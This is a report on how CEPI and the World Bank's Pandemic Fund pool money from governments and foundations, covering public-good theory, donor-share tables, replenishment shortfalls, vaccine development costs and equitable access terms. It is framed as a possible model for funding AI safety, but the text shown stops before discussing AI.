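# CEPI and the Pandemic Fund: joint financing by foundations and governments, and what it suggests for AI safety

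## What are CEPI and the Pandemic Fund, and what gap were they created to fill?

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays companies, universities and research institutes to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases that have little commercial market, such as Lassa fever and Nipah virus infection. It launched in January 2017 and is a Norwegian non-profit association. The Pandemic Fund, set up by the World Bank in 2022, gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers to catch outbreaks early. Both pool money from governments and private foundations, mainly the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a London charity that funds health research. Some AI safety work also benefits people who have not paid for it, and the two funds could be a model for financing it.

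CEPI set out to raise $1 billion. By November 2019 it had secured about $820 million, including "aligned" investments as well as direct ones (Bernasconi, Kristiansen and colleagues, *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases*, 2019). It has gained funders since then, and they now include more than 30 national governments, the European Commission and the two foundations. The Pandemic Fund opened in September 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges (Gold, *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*, 2022).

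A pledge is a publicly announced promise of money. It becomes a contribution only when the donor and the fund sign an agreement, and the amount contributed can differ from the amount pledged. Many funds of this kind rely on replenishments, which are periodic campaigns to ask donors for the next several years of money.

### Two kinds of public good

Economists call something a public good if one party's use of it leaves no less for others and its suppliers cannot easily withhold it from people who have not paid. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of star-gazing, since one person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing away from another's. Because people can use a public good without paying, everyone has a reason to let somebody else pay. Within a country, the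 state solves this problem by taxing people. No authority can tax countries, so public goods that cross borders depend on governments or private donors choosing to pay for them.

How bad the problem gets depends on how the separate efforts add up. Economists used to assume that they simply sum, as cuts in carbon emissions do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside that one. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for what each participant supplies and X for the amount that everyone ends up with:

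- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁, …, xₙ

A best-shot good is a public good whose supply depends on the single most successful effort, and a weakest-link good is one whose supply depends on the least capable participant.

A vaccine against a rare virus is close to a best-shot good, because once one laboratory has found a formula that works, the failures of the others no longer matter. Barrett's example is polio. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed their vaccines in the United States with money from the March of Dimes, a private foundation, and the whole world has used them since. Brown and Susskind (2020), in *International cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also class vaccine discovery as best-shot, but they point out that a country can keep others from using a vaccine's intellectual property more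 easily than it can keep them from using knowledge about good treatment. Doses are private goods, since only one person can use each dose. So the knowledge behind a vaccine becomes a public good in practice only if whoever controls it lets others use it. CEPI's "equitable access terms" are meant to secure this through contract conditions on price, supply and know-how, so that poorer countries can get the vaccines it funds.

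Worldwide outbreak detection looks more like a weakest-link good. Barrett recounts that in the SARS outbreak of 2003, Chinese authorities kept the disease secret, other countries could not prepare, and the virus spread around the world within weeks. Michaud, who applies the same framework to surveillance, finds that national capacities are generally weak and attributes the late recognition of new epidemics to that weakness. But Brown and Susskind treat only stopping the spread of a virus as a weakest-link good. They consider surveillance a "threshold" good, provided once a critical number of countries have tracking systems. A fund can stop when enough countries are covered if surveillance is a threshold good, but has to reach the worst-equipped countries if it is a weakest-link good. Brown and Susskind seem right about learning how a known virus behaves. Catching a new virus, however, depends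 on the capacity of the country where it first appears, and since nobody knows beforehand which country that will be, the weakest-link rule is the safer approximation.

Hirshleifer's main result was that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule, and worse under the best-shot rule, than it is for ordinary summation goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same ordering when they had people play the games. This is because anyone who holds back when the smallest effort sets the total lowers it for himself too, while someone who expects another participant to do better when only the largest effort counts gains nothing by trying.

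Outbreak detection would need little outside support if every country could afford its own part of the system. Barrett notes that, with smallpox, most countries had every reason to eliminate the disease, but some poor ones lacked the means, so outside money had to make up the difference. Much of the gap in detection is likewise a shortage of funds in particular places, which grants can fill.

The difficulty with vaccines is motive. Barrett compares B₁, the benefit of a vaccine to the country that gains most from it, with C, the cost of developing it. If B₁ is larger than C, that country will probably make sure the vaccine is developed, whatever the others do. The United States was in this position with polio. If C is larger than B₁ but smaller than the total benefit to all countries, the world would gain from having the vaccine, but no single country would gain enough to pay for it. Vaccines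 against diseases that mostly spare rich countries fall into this range, so they depend on someone organising a joint effort or donating the money.

### Why firms leave epidemic vaccines alone

Profit gives companies too little reason to develop vaccines for epidemic diseases, though in most of medicine it leads them to fill the gaps governments leave. *Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund* (Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar, 2015) explains why. A new vaccine cost between $500 million and $1 billion or more, including the factory. About 7% of the projects that reached preclinical development (laboratory and animal work) led to a licensed product. Only four large manufacturers still focused on developing vaccines, and they preferred those with a large market.

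An epidemic virus, by contrast, may not reappear for a decade, and when it does, the people who need the vaccine are usually poor. Barrett, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, adds that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys vaccines for many developing countries at once and bargains the price down, which helps children now but discourages firms from developing new vaccines. Firms also have reason to doubt that rich governments will pay full price in an emergency. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro unless the company cut its price, which it did. A firm with an epidemic vaccine would make nearly all its sales in emergencies, when governments are most tempted to do this.

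Testing is also a problem. A candidate vaccine normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group of healthy volunteers, phase 2 looks at immune responses and dosing in a larger group, and phase 3 measures whether vaccinated people catch the disease less often. Phase 3 has to take place where the disease is spreading. Bernasconi and colleagues note that many of these viruses cause sporadic, unpredictable and deadly outbreaks, in which a traditional phase 3 trial may be impossible for practical or ethical reasons. A company could therefore have a promising candidate for years without being able to find out whether it works.

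Vaccine candidates tend to get stuck earlier than that, in what Plotkin and colleagues call the valley of death. It consists of the steps right after good results in animals: manufacture to regulators' standards, a phase 1 trial, and first evidence of a protective immune response. Universities and small biotechnology firms do much of the discovery, but few of them can pay for these steps. The rest need an investor or a big manufacturer to pay, and neither has much reason to do so when the vaccine has no market.

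Outside money can help in two ways. One is a purchase fund, proposed by the economist Michael Kremer, which would commit in advance to buying a successful vaccine at an agreed price per dose, so the donor pays only for success. Researchers Kremer cites estimated that firms would need to expect a market of $250–500 million a year. Barrett worries that a government can easily announce such a commitment and just as easily back out once the firm has spent its money. The scheme is also harder to apply to epidemic viruses, because nobody can say how many doses the buyer will need, or when.

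The alternative is push funding, which means paying for research and development in advance rather than promising to buy the finished product. Firms do not have to trust a promise, because the money arrives while they work. The funder carries the risk of failure instead, and at a success rate of 7%, a donor who backs a single early candidate will most likely end up with nothing. Ten candidates would give roughly even odds of at least one licensed vaccine if their chances were independent. The true odds are probably worse, since vaccines against the same virus can fail for the same reason. This is a fair argument for pooling money, because few donors would want to pay for ten attempts on their own for each of several diseases that their citizens may never catch. CEPI relies on push funding and backs several candidates for each virus.

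### The Ebola epidemic of 2013–16

Ebola turned this from a complaint among vaccine specialists into a political matter. Plotkin and colleagues report that by 2009 researchers had tested at least seven Ebola vaccines in monkeys, with encouraging results. Before the West African epidemic, only one of the seven had been tested in healthy human volunteers, and its developers later abandoned it. None had reached the later stages that lead to a licence, and no candidate existed in large enough quantities to use in an emergency.

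Bernasconi and colleagues, most of whom worked at CEPI, count about 15 Ebola vaccines in preclinical development in 2014. Many of the first to reach field trials had been in development for more than a decade, but starting those trials still took a year. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, and Bernasconi and colleagues cite an estimate of over $53 billion for its economic and social cost.

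Plotkin and colleagues argued that if a fund had taken just one candidate through human tests of safety and immune response before 2014, health workers could have begun vaccinating at the start of the epidemic, potentially saving thousands of lives. That claim is somewhat too strong. The one candidate that did reach human tests came to nothing, so a fund would have had to develop several to have a good one ready. A vaccine that has passed only the early phases is also still unproven, so the first vaccinations would themselves have been part of a trial. But it seems hard to deny that early safety testing and a small stockpile would have removed a good part of the year's delay. The emergency response had cost an estimated $8 billion by mid-2015, while the fund that the three authors proposed would have started with $2 billion.

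### From a journal article to CEPI

Their article, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2015 while the epidemic was still going on, set out a fairly detailed design for the fund. Scientists, institutions and biotechnology companies would compete for grants, an independent panel would review the science, and the fund would renew a grant only if the project met its milestones. It would support projects through phase 2 and the production of a small stockpile. A pharmaceutical company would remain responsible for phase 3, probably with government help.

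Plotkin and colleagues wanted governments to provide half the money, with foundations and industry providing the rest. This mix was unusual for global health. Governments then supplied 95% of the income of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and 80% of the income of Gavi, the alliance that buys childhood vaccines for poor countries. One of the three, Jeremy Farrar, was at Wellcome, a foundation, so the idea had a foundation at least close to it from the start. But in Princeton SPIA's *Global Vaccine-Development Fund Could Save Thousands of Lives, Billions of Dollars* (2015), a notice published that August by the university's school of public affairs, Adel Mahmoud said that the conversation with philanthropists and governments about funding had yet to take place.

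Accounts differ on exactly when CEPI was conceived, but Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023), in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access*, find agreement that the idea, long in circulation, gained momentum in October 2015 at a meeting in Oslo hosted by the World Health Organization (WHO). Its backers consolidated their plans in January 2016 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and launched CEPI there a year later. Its five founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome, and the World Economic Forum.

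CEPI kept most of the 2015 design but limited it to epidemic threats. Plotkin and colleagues had also wanted to fund vaccines against Lyme disease and West Nile virus, and to improve existing ones against whooping cough and influenza. CEPI took most of its targets from a WHO list of priority diseases: Lassa, Nipah, MERS (which is caused by a coronavirus) and, later, Rift Valley fever. It added chikungunya from a WHO watch list. It also funded general methods of making vaccines quickly against "Disease X", WHO's name for a pathogen not yet identified.

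### The G20 and the Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund began with an independent panel that the G20, the group of leading rich and developing economies, set up in response to COVID-19. In 2021 the panel recommended a new international fund against pandemic threats, and the G20 then asked the World Bank to create one. Ravelo and Gold (2022), in *How a new pandemic preparedness fund at the World Bank could work*, describe it as a financial intermediary fund, a pooled fund for which the World Bank acts as trustee while a separate board decides on grants. The money reaches countries through accredited bodies called implementing entities, such as development banks and UN agencies.

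The case for the Pandemic Fund rested on an estimate by WHO and the World Bank that preparedness needed at least $10.5 billion a year in new money. Its grants were meant to strengthen the core capacities countries need to carry out the International Health Regulations, the legal rules on how states prevent and report outbreaks. Many governments had long been unable to meet those rules in full. In 2003 the rules required countries to report only three diseases, so China broke no legal duty by concealing SARS. A later revision widened the rules but, as Barrett complained in 2006, did not supply the surveillance capacity. A health ministry without a laboratory that can identify an outbreak would struggle to report one, even if the rules required it.

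The proposal went to the World Bank's board at the end of June 2022, as officials hurried to finish before the Bank's financial year closed. By then donors had pledged more than $1 billion, including $450 million each from the United States and the European Commission. The Bank's paper left open whether donors would replenish the fund occasionally or regularly. The fund formally launched on 9 September with $1.4 billion in pledges, about 13% of one year's estimated funding gap. Amanda Glassman of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, had already warned that the fund's success would depend entirely on whether it was large enough.

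Gates and Wellcome were also among the Pandemic Fund's early donors, and foundations received one seat on its 21-member board. But governments had commissioned the fund and the World Bank had drafted it, whereas foundations had contributed staff and money to CEPI from the beginning. The foundations' smaller role in the Pandemic Fund may partly reflect how much money was needed. Each of the two committed about $100 million to CEPI in its first years, a tenth of CEPI's target. The same sum would cover less than 1% of the annual shortfall in preparedness funding estimated by WHO and the World Bank.

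## How did the foundations' part in CEPI change as government money grew?

When CEPI launched in January 2017, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome had promised more than two-fifths of its money. In 2022–26 private donors, in practice the same two foundations, provided 19% of its core funding, which pays for its regular portfolio but not COVID-19 vaccines. The foundations were giving a good deal more by then, but governments had increased their giving faster.

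### The launch pledges

CEPI began with $460 million from Gates, Wellcome and the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway, according to *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response* (2017), a launch announcement by the World Economic Forum, one of the founders. Fortune (2017) reported that the two foundations would each give $100 million over five years, together about 43% of the total. *Pharma, Gates Foundation Form Global Vaccine Partnership CEPI*, a trade press article from DCAT Value Chain Insights, breaks down the funding by donor. Japan was to give about $25 million a year, or $125 million over the five years, and Norway one billion kroner, then worth $120 million. Germany committed €10 million ($10.7 million) for 2017 and planned to add more later.

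Japan and Norway each promised more than either foundation did. The case for giving the foundations a special place in CEPI's origins rests on the year before, when CEPI had formed "without serious funding", according to Science's *A half-billion-dollar bid to develop vaccines against the next viral threat* (2017). The World Economic Forum traces the idea to some of the launch partners who met at Davos in January 2016, and Jeremy Farrar, a co-author of the 2015 proposal, was at Wellcome. This is decent evidence that the foundations helped to design CEPI, but weak evidence that they led the work, because the launch partners included governments too, and outside scientists sat on the planning committees. One of these scientists was the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, whose committees helped to choose CEPI's first target diseases, according to CIDRAP News' *New $460 million effort takes aim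 at MERS, Lassa, Nipah*, published by the centre he directs at the University of Minnesota.

Two of CEPI's five founders, the World Economic Forum and India, were not among its initial donors. India still does not appear in CEPI's donor ledger of 29 April 2026. The ledger covers only money given or promised to CEPI itself, so it would not include any Indian government spending on similar vaccine research at home.

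Foundations provided about two-fifths of CEPI's launch money, but nobody seems to have intended them to keep paying that share. Governments provided about 57%, already more than the half that Plotkin and colleagues had proposed, and industry provided none. John-Arne Røttingen, CEPI's interim head, told Science that he hoped more countries would contribute, and compared their payments to an insurance premium for global health security.

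Devex, a development news site, reported in *CEPI a year in* that new commitments from Belgium, Australia and Canada had raised CEPI's total to $625 million a year after its launch. This was still short of the $700 million in promises that the founders had spoken of at the launch. If the foundations' pledges had not changed, their share was 32% of the $625 million, and would have been 24% of the $820 million that CEPI had secured by November 2019.

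### Private and state money in the ledger

CEPI's ledger records what each donor has contributed or pledged in each five-year period. The table uses the 29 April 2026 edition and gives amounts in millions of US dollars. The government rows are the totals minus private money, and the COVID-19 rows are all money minus core funding.

| | 2017–21 | 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Core funding, private donors | 188 | 323 |
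| Core funding, governments | 601 | 1,379 |
| **Private share of core funding** | **24%** | **19%** |
| COVID-19 money, private donors | 49 | 26 |
| COVID-19 money, governments | 1,274 | 379 |
| All money, private donors | 237 | 349 |
| All money, governments | 1,875 | 1,758 |
| **Private share of all money** | **11%** | **17%** |

The "private donors" category covers slightly more than the two foundations. In the December 2023 edition of the ledger, CEPI (2024) credited Wellcome with $192.4 million for 2022–26, Gates with $155.3 million, and all other private donors together with $1.3 million. Several companies and smaller charities, including Nestlé and the Paul G. Allen Family Foundation, are listed with no contributions for that period. CEPI also received some private money specifically for the pandemic, when members of the public could give through a UN Foundation appeal. The foundations'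 own share in 2017–21 was therefore probably a little below the figures in the table.

The private share of CEPI's core funding fell from 24% ($188 million of $789 million) to 19% ($323 million of $1,702 million) between the periods because government funding grew faster. Private core funding grew by 72% and government core funding by 129%. To keep their share at 24%, private donors would have had to give about $431 million, some $108 million more than they did. These figures are not evidence that the foundations were withdrawing.

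The private share of total funding rose because the surge of government money for COVID-19 ended. Governments gave about $895 million less for COVID-19 in the later period and about $778 million more for core work, so their total giving fell slightly. Private donors gave $112 million more, which raised their share from 11% ($237 million of $2,112 million) to 17% ($349 million of $2,107 million). If governments had kept up their COVID-19 giving while also increasing core funding, the private share would have stayed below 12%.

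The core figures are the better guide to the foundations' role, since core funding pays for the work that markets and single governments neglect. In Barrett's terms, the benefit of a COVID-19 vaccine to a single rich country clearly exceeded the cost of developing one. Governments therefore had a strong reason to pay, and private donors supplied less than 4% of CEPI's COVID-19 money in 2017–21. A Lassa vaccine offers most donor governments no such return, so it is more surprising that governments more than doubled their core funding, though the memory of the pandemic must have contributed.

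Together the foundations provided a fifth of core funding, but each gave well over twice as much as the average public donor. More than 30 governments and the European Commission support CEPI, and their $1,758 million for 2022–26 averages less than $60 million each. Wellcome gave more than the United States had promised ($150 million) and more than the European Commission had contributed or promised by the end of 2023 ($105 million).

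The foundations also signed early. By December 2023, all of their money for 2022–26 was under agreement, while $139 million of the governments' money, about 8%, was still only pledged. Between the December 2023 and April 2026 editions of the ledger, the government total rose by about $107 million and the private total did not change.

### How the money reaches CEPI

Donors can give to CEPI's common pool or earmark their money for a particular purpose. Pooled money suits CEPI because it backs several candidates for each virus and has to be able to move money from one to another. Global Affairs Canada, for example, classes one of its grants as core support, meaning support for the organisation rather than for one project, in its project record *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations*. It paid out 10 million Canadian dollars under the grant in February 2026.

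COVID-19 money was the largest case of earmarking, making up $1,323 million (63%) of the $2,112 million that CEPI raised for 2017–21. Because this money was not for vaccines against other diseases, such as Nipah, the total makes CEPI look much richer in those years than it was. The division between funding periods is also unclear, because CEPI counted some money given for COVID-19 work in 2021 as a down payment on 2022–26.

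Governments fund CEPI from different budgets. *Invest in innovations*, CEPI's page for prospective donors, mentions those for health, science, development and security. The EU pays from its research programme, Horizon Europe, which together with its predecessor has co-funded CEPI's work on chikungunya, Rift Valley fever and the virus family that includes Ebola. This variety gives CEPI some protection, because a cut in foreign aid need not affect a research budget. But each payment also depends on the rules and timetable of the budget it comes from. In the 2023 ledger, the Commission had $69.9 million under agreement and exactly half as much, $34.95 million, still pledged, which looks like two annual instalments signed and one to come.

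Annual budgets are awkward for push funding, which has to pay for research as it happens. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which raises money for vaccines on the bond market, can make future government payments available early. A government makes a binding promise to pay IFFIm a fixed amount every year. IFFIm sells bonds backed by that promise, hands over the proceeds straight away, and repays investors as the government's instalments come in. Norway has used IFFIm to bring forward part of its support for CEPI.

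Some made-up numbers show what this costs. Suppose a government promises $20 million a year for five years, starting a year from now, and investors want 3% interest. Leaving fees aside, IFFIm can raise

20/1.03 + 20/1.03² + 20/1.03³ + 20/1.03⁴ + 20/1.03⁵ ≈ $91.6 million

today. The government still pays $100 million in all, and the missing $8.4 million goes to the bondholders. Frontloading therefore buys time and adds no money. That can be a good bargain for a vaccine developer, because a candidate that is still waiting for its next grant when an outbreak starts may miss its only chance of a trial for years. But the government has then committed its later budgets, and CEPI cannot expect the same instalments a second time. Foundations with large endowments have less need of such arrangements, since they can pay early out of what they already own.

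### The missed target for 2022–26

CEPI first asked for $3.5 billion for 2022–26. The two foundations pledged first, in January 2022, with a combined $300 million. The United Kingdom followed with $211 million and Japan with $300 million, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*. The foundations had announced their money alongside three governments at the 2017 launch, so "first payers" describes their role better in this second round than in the first.

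Together with $236 million left over from COVID-19 work, these pledges gave CEPI just over $1 billion before the replenishment formally began. Another eleven governments then pledged about $484 million. The largest pledges came from the United States ($150 million), Norway ($111 million), Germany ($87 million) and Australia ($74 million), and the smallest from Mexico ($1 million). This brought the total to about $1.5 billion, or 44% of the target. Devex noted that several earlier donors had pledged nothing.

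CEPI later cut the target to $2.6 billion. By April 2026 it had raised $2.11 billion, 81% of the reduced target and 60% of the original one. The total had grown by well over half a billion dollars between the 2022 pledges and the 2026 ledger. Most governments that had supported CEPI kept doing so, and some added money after the replenishment, but they were much less dependable in providing the amount CEPI had said it needed.

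The foundations could not have made up the difference. Reaching the reduced target would have taken about $490 million more, which is more than they gave in the whole period. The gap to the original target was about four times what they gave. A foundation can perhaps keep a fund of this size going through a bad year, but it cannot cover the shortfall when governments decide to give less than the plan requires.

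The United States is the clearest example of a donor whose support stopped. By the end of 2023 it had signed for $105 million of the $150 million it had pledged, and CEPI's annual report shows no American money due in 2025 or 2026, so the remaining $45 million could have arrived only in 2024. The Trump administration began a review of foreign aid in January 2025, and *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review*, a series by the health policy research organisation KFF, tracks the status of programmes including CEPI. The American pledge was about 7% of CEPI's money for the period. Losing a donor of that size hurts, but CEPI can survive it, which is an advantage of having more than 30 governments as donors.

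### Raising money for 2027–31

CEPI puts the cost of its next five-year plan, CEPI 3.0, at $3.6 billion. By February 2026 it had $1.1 billion of this and was seeking the other $2.5 billion (Ravelo, 2026, *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*). The $1.1 billion consists of early pledges from Germany and money carried over from earlier grants by backers such as Gates and Wellcome for existing vaccine programmes. The carried-over money is not new, so adding it to the foundations' giving for earlier years risks counting it twice.

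Donors announced their next pledges to CEPI at two events in 2026, both during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The EU and Singapore pledged money in May (CEPI, 2026), and Norway, the United Kingdom and Ethiopia did so in September (CEPI, 2026). The table compares these pledges with what the same donors had promised for 2022–26.

| Donor | For 2022–26 | Announced for CEPI 3.0 |
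|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $211 million (£160 million) | up to $134 million (£100 million) |
| Norway | $111 million | $106 million (NOK 1 billion) |
| Singapore | $15 million | $12 million, for 2027–30 |
| European Union | $105 million, by December 2023 | up to €73.7 million, for 2026 and 2027 |
| Germany | $87 million | early pledge, outside the $2.5 billion |

Ethiopia promised to continue its support without naming a sum. Its contribution must be small, because the British and Norwegian pledges already account for the whole $240 million that CEPI announced for the three countries. The April 2026 ledger also included $26.8 million from the United Kingdom that may be part of the £100 million, so it is safer to count only the September figure. About half of the EU's money is for 2026 and so falls under the current plan. The EU commitment also has a ceiling, which CEPI's announcement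 left out. *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, gives the amount as "up to" €73.7 million.

If the EU's money is split evenly between its two years, new pledges towards the $2.5 billion total roughly $295 million, or 12%. It is too early to call this a failure, because the large pledges in 2022 came in the first months of the new period, and the next period does not start until January 2027. Japan and the United States, which together promised $450 million in 2022, are not among the donors so far.

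Individual donors' pledges are less encouraging. Britain, Norway and Singapore together pledged $337 million in 2022 and have now pledged $252 million, a quarter less, even though an Ebola epidemic is in the news. Singapore's money covers only four years, and any of the three could add more later. But Norway, perhaps CEPI's most reliable government donor, has promised the same billion kroner it promised at the launch almost ten years ago. That sum has fallen in value from $120 million to $106 million, before adjusting for inflation. CEPI says the EU's commitment keeps EU funding at its current annual level.

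Neither Gates nor Wellcome appears to have made a new pledge to CEPI between April and mid-October 2026. The World Health Summit (2026) published a list of major commitments when it closed in Berlin on 14 October. The list includes $100 million for preventing stillbirths from Gates and Wellcome Leap, a non-profit that Wellcome founded, but nothing for CEPI. One summit's list is thin evidence of the foundations' intentions, and if they keep to their earlier timetable, they will announce their pledges in January. So far, though, governments have made the first new pledges, whereas the foundations pledged first in 2022. The foundations' part in the new plan currently consists of money they had already given.

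Even if private donors again provided $349 million, governments would have to supply about $2.15 billion of the $2.5 billion, on top of what Germany has already promised. That $2.15 billion is over a fifth more than governments gave in total for 2022–26.

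## How does CEPI turn pooled money into vaccines, and what has it produced?

By the end of 2025, nine years after its launch, CEPI had a portfolio of projects worth $3.59 billion and had paid out $2.59 billion. Only one vaccine against a priority disease, chikungunya, had won a licence, and the target was two. CEPI also funds antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that protect people at once but only for a limited time, and none of those had a licence. About two-fifths of everything donors have given CEPI was for COVID-19, so dividing the whole sum by one vaccine would overstate what that vaccine cost.

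### One award, from call to licence

Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, causes fever and joint pain that can last for months. The French company Valneva was developing a vaccine from a live, weakened form of the virus. When Bernasconi and colleagues listed CEPI's awards in November 2019, Valneva had one worth up to $23.4 million and its vaccine candidate was in phase 1 trials.

Before making such an award, CEPI chooses a disease, drawing on WHO's priority list. WHO lists diseases that could cause an epidemic and for which countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and it reviews the list every year. The list is a fairly good guide to future outbreaks. Six of the ten priority pathogens caused outbreaks in 2018 alone. CEPI can also choose diseases that aren't on the list, as it did with chikungunya.

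CEPI then publishes a call for proposals. By late 2019 it had issued three, two for vaccine candidates against named diseases and one for "platforms", the general methods intended for Disease X. The calls have since become more directive. In its April 2026 call, CEPI (2026) urges applicants to make contact before writing a proposal and rules out proposals that do not fit the current needs of its portfolio. This is closer to buying what the portfolio lacks than to choosing the best science on offer, as a research council would. The call includes an "exploratory" award of up to $1 million over at most 18 months for the design and early testing of a new candidate.

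Under CEPI's *Terms of Reference* (2025) for its Portfolio Strategy and Management Board, a committee on vaccine research, development and manufacturing gives technical advice, and the board endorses new investments. CEPI's Scientific Advisory Committee is consulted only "as required", so it advises on awards but does not decide them.

The contract divides the work into stages, each ending in a review called a "stage gate". The developer must show that it has met targets fixed in advance, and the next payment depends on the result. The technical committee recommends whether the project should continue, and the board approves the recommendation. Because push funding leaves the risk of failure with CEPI, these reviews are its main protection against spending more on failing projects.

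Valneva continued its project, and in 2021 it partnered with Instituto Butantan, a public vaccine manufacturer in Brazil, and ran a trial in Brazilian adolescents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the vaccine, under the name Ixchiq, in November 2023. In 2024 CEPI added $41.3 million to the award to fund trials in children aged 1 to 11 and in pregnant women, in countries where outbreaks are likely. Pandemic PACT's *CEPI expands partnership with Valneva with $41.3 million to support broader access*, an entry in a database of research grants, lists the original agreement at $24.6 million, for a total of about $66 million.

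Ixchiq went from a phase 1 candidate to a licence in four years, which is quick, but CEPI cannot take all the credit. CEPI acknowledges on its page about the vaccine that Valneva had developed and funded it before CEPI became involved. Chikungunya vaccines can also be sold to travellers from rich countries, and a second one, from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, won an American licence in February 2025 without CEPI having paid for its development. CEPI's money more clearly improved access. Valneva transferred its technology to Butantan, which can now make the vaccine locally, and the agreement guarantees poorer countries in the region priority supply at an affordable price when they have an outbreak.

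### Why CEPI backs several candidates for each disease

Lassa fever, a West African disease spread mainly by rodents, has no comparable market, so it is a better example of what CEPI does when nobody else will pay. By November 2019 CEPI was supporting five Lassa vaccines, though some of the awards also covered other diseases.

| Developer | Maximum award | Also covers | Type of vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
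| Themis Bioscience | $58.5 million | MERS, chikungunya | Engineered virus |
| Inovio | $56.0 million | MERS | DNA |
| International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI) | $54.9 million | – | Engineered virus |
| Profectus, Emergent and PATH | $36.0 million | – | Engineered virus |
| Janssen and the University of Oxford | $19.0 million | MERS, Nipah | Engineered virus |

CEPI was also backing four candidates each for MERS and Nipah and two each for Rift Valley fever and chikungunya. Bernasconi and colleagues explain that vaccine development is still largely trial and error, so nobody can tell beforehand which technology will work in people.

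The chikungunya programme shows the value of funding more than one candidate. In 2019, Themis's vaccine was listed as in phase 3, while Valneva's was in phase 1. Merck bought Themis in 2020, and the Themis vaccine has never reached the market. A funder that had backed only the leading candidate would have ended up with no vaccine.

All five Lassa vaccines could still fail for the same reason, because they present the same surface protein to the immune system and it may turn out to be a poor target. Four of them also use a harmless virus to carry a piece of the Lassa virus into the body, and two of those use the same carrier. Only IAVI's candidate has reached phase 2a, the first and smaller part of phase 2, in a trial that began in West Africa in 2024.

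### What failure does to the price

The cost of a successful vaccine has to include the money spent on candidates that failed. In a hypothetical three-stage programme, if one candidate in five survives preclinical work and half of the rest survive each of the next two stages, it takes 20 candidates on average to produce one success.

| Stage | Cost per candidate | Chance of success | Candidates needed for one success | Total cost |
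|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | $10 million | 1 in 5 | 20 | $200 million |
| Phase 1 | $10 million | 1 in 2 | 4 | $40 million |
| Phase 2a | $20 million | 1 in 2 | 2 | $40 million |

A single candidate that never stumbled would cost $40 million. The expected cost of one success is $280 million, seven times as much. In general, if the stages cost c₁, c₂ and c₃ and their chances of success are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected cost of a success is

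C = c₁/(p₁p₂p₃) + c₂/(p₂p₃) + c₃/p₃

Most of the money goes to the cheapest kind of work, because so many candidates have to pass through it. Without stage gates, the funder in this example would carry all 20 candidates through every stage regardless of results and spend $800 million. Starting with four candidates at phase 1 would reduce the expected cost to $80 million, which is why CEPI likes to pick up candidates that somebody else has already brought through animal testing.

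An expected budget of $280 million produces one success on average, but doesn't guarantee one. Each of the 20 candidates has a 5% chance of succeeding, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To be 90% sure of at least one success, the funder would need 45 candidates and an expected budget of $630 million, or more if the candidates share a weakness.

*Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas and colleagues, 2018) uses data from real projects to estimate that bringing one candidate from preclinical work to the end of phase 2a costs $31–68 million if nothing fails. With failures included, one success costs $319–469 million. At least one success against each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost a minimum of $2.8–3.7 billion. This is less than eleven times the figure for a single disease because some of the diseases already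 had candidates in human trials.

CEPI's donors gave $789 million in core funding in its first five years, which was too little for a programme covering all 11 diseases, so CEPI was right to choose fewer. Even so, its 2019 awards for named diseases come to about $405 million, or a little over $20 million per candidate, which is less than Gouglas and colleagues' lowest cost estimate for a candidate that never fails. With that much funding, nobody should have expected a licensed vaccine for every disease on the list. This does not prove that CEPI spread its money too widely, because some developers had money of their own and some started further along.

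CEPI did not at first promise a licensed vaccine. It followed the 2015 design, which ended with phase 2 trials and a small stockpile of unlicensed doses, so counting licences misses any benefit from such a stockpile. The estimate of $2.8–3.7 billion stops even earlier, at phase 2a, and so excludes the later trials and the manufacturing process that a licence requires.

### Terms for poorer countries

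CEPI's equitable access terms are meant to get vaccines first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, whether or not they can pay. How firmly the terms should bind companies has been disputed almost since the beginning.

CEPI's first equitable access policy, from 2017, set detailed conditions on price, intellectual property and data. Large vaccine companies objected, and in December 2018 CEPI's board replaced it with a much shorter statement of principles. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, protested in an open letter the following year. It considered the new policy a step backwards because the public text no longer contained specific commitments, and access would depend on what CEPI could negotiate privately with each company. CEPI replied that one rigid set of terms had put off companies whose skills it needed, and that the obligations would now go into individual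 contracts. *Finding equipoise* (Huneycutt et al., 2020), which several CEPI staff co-wrote, sets out this reply.

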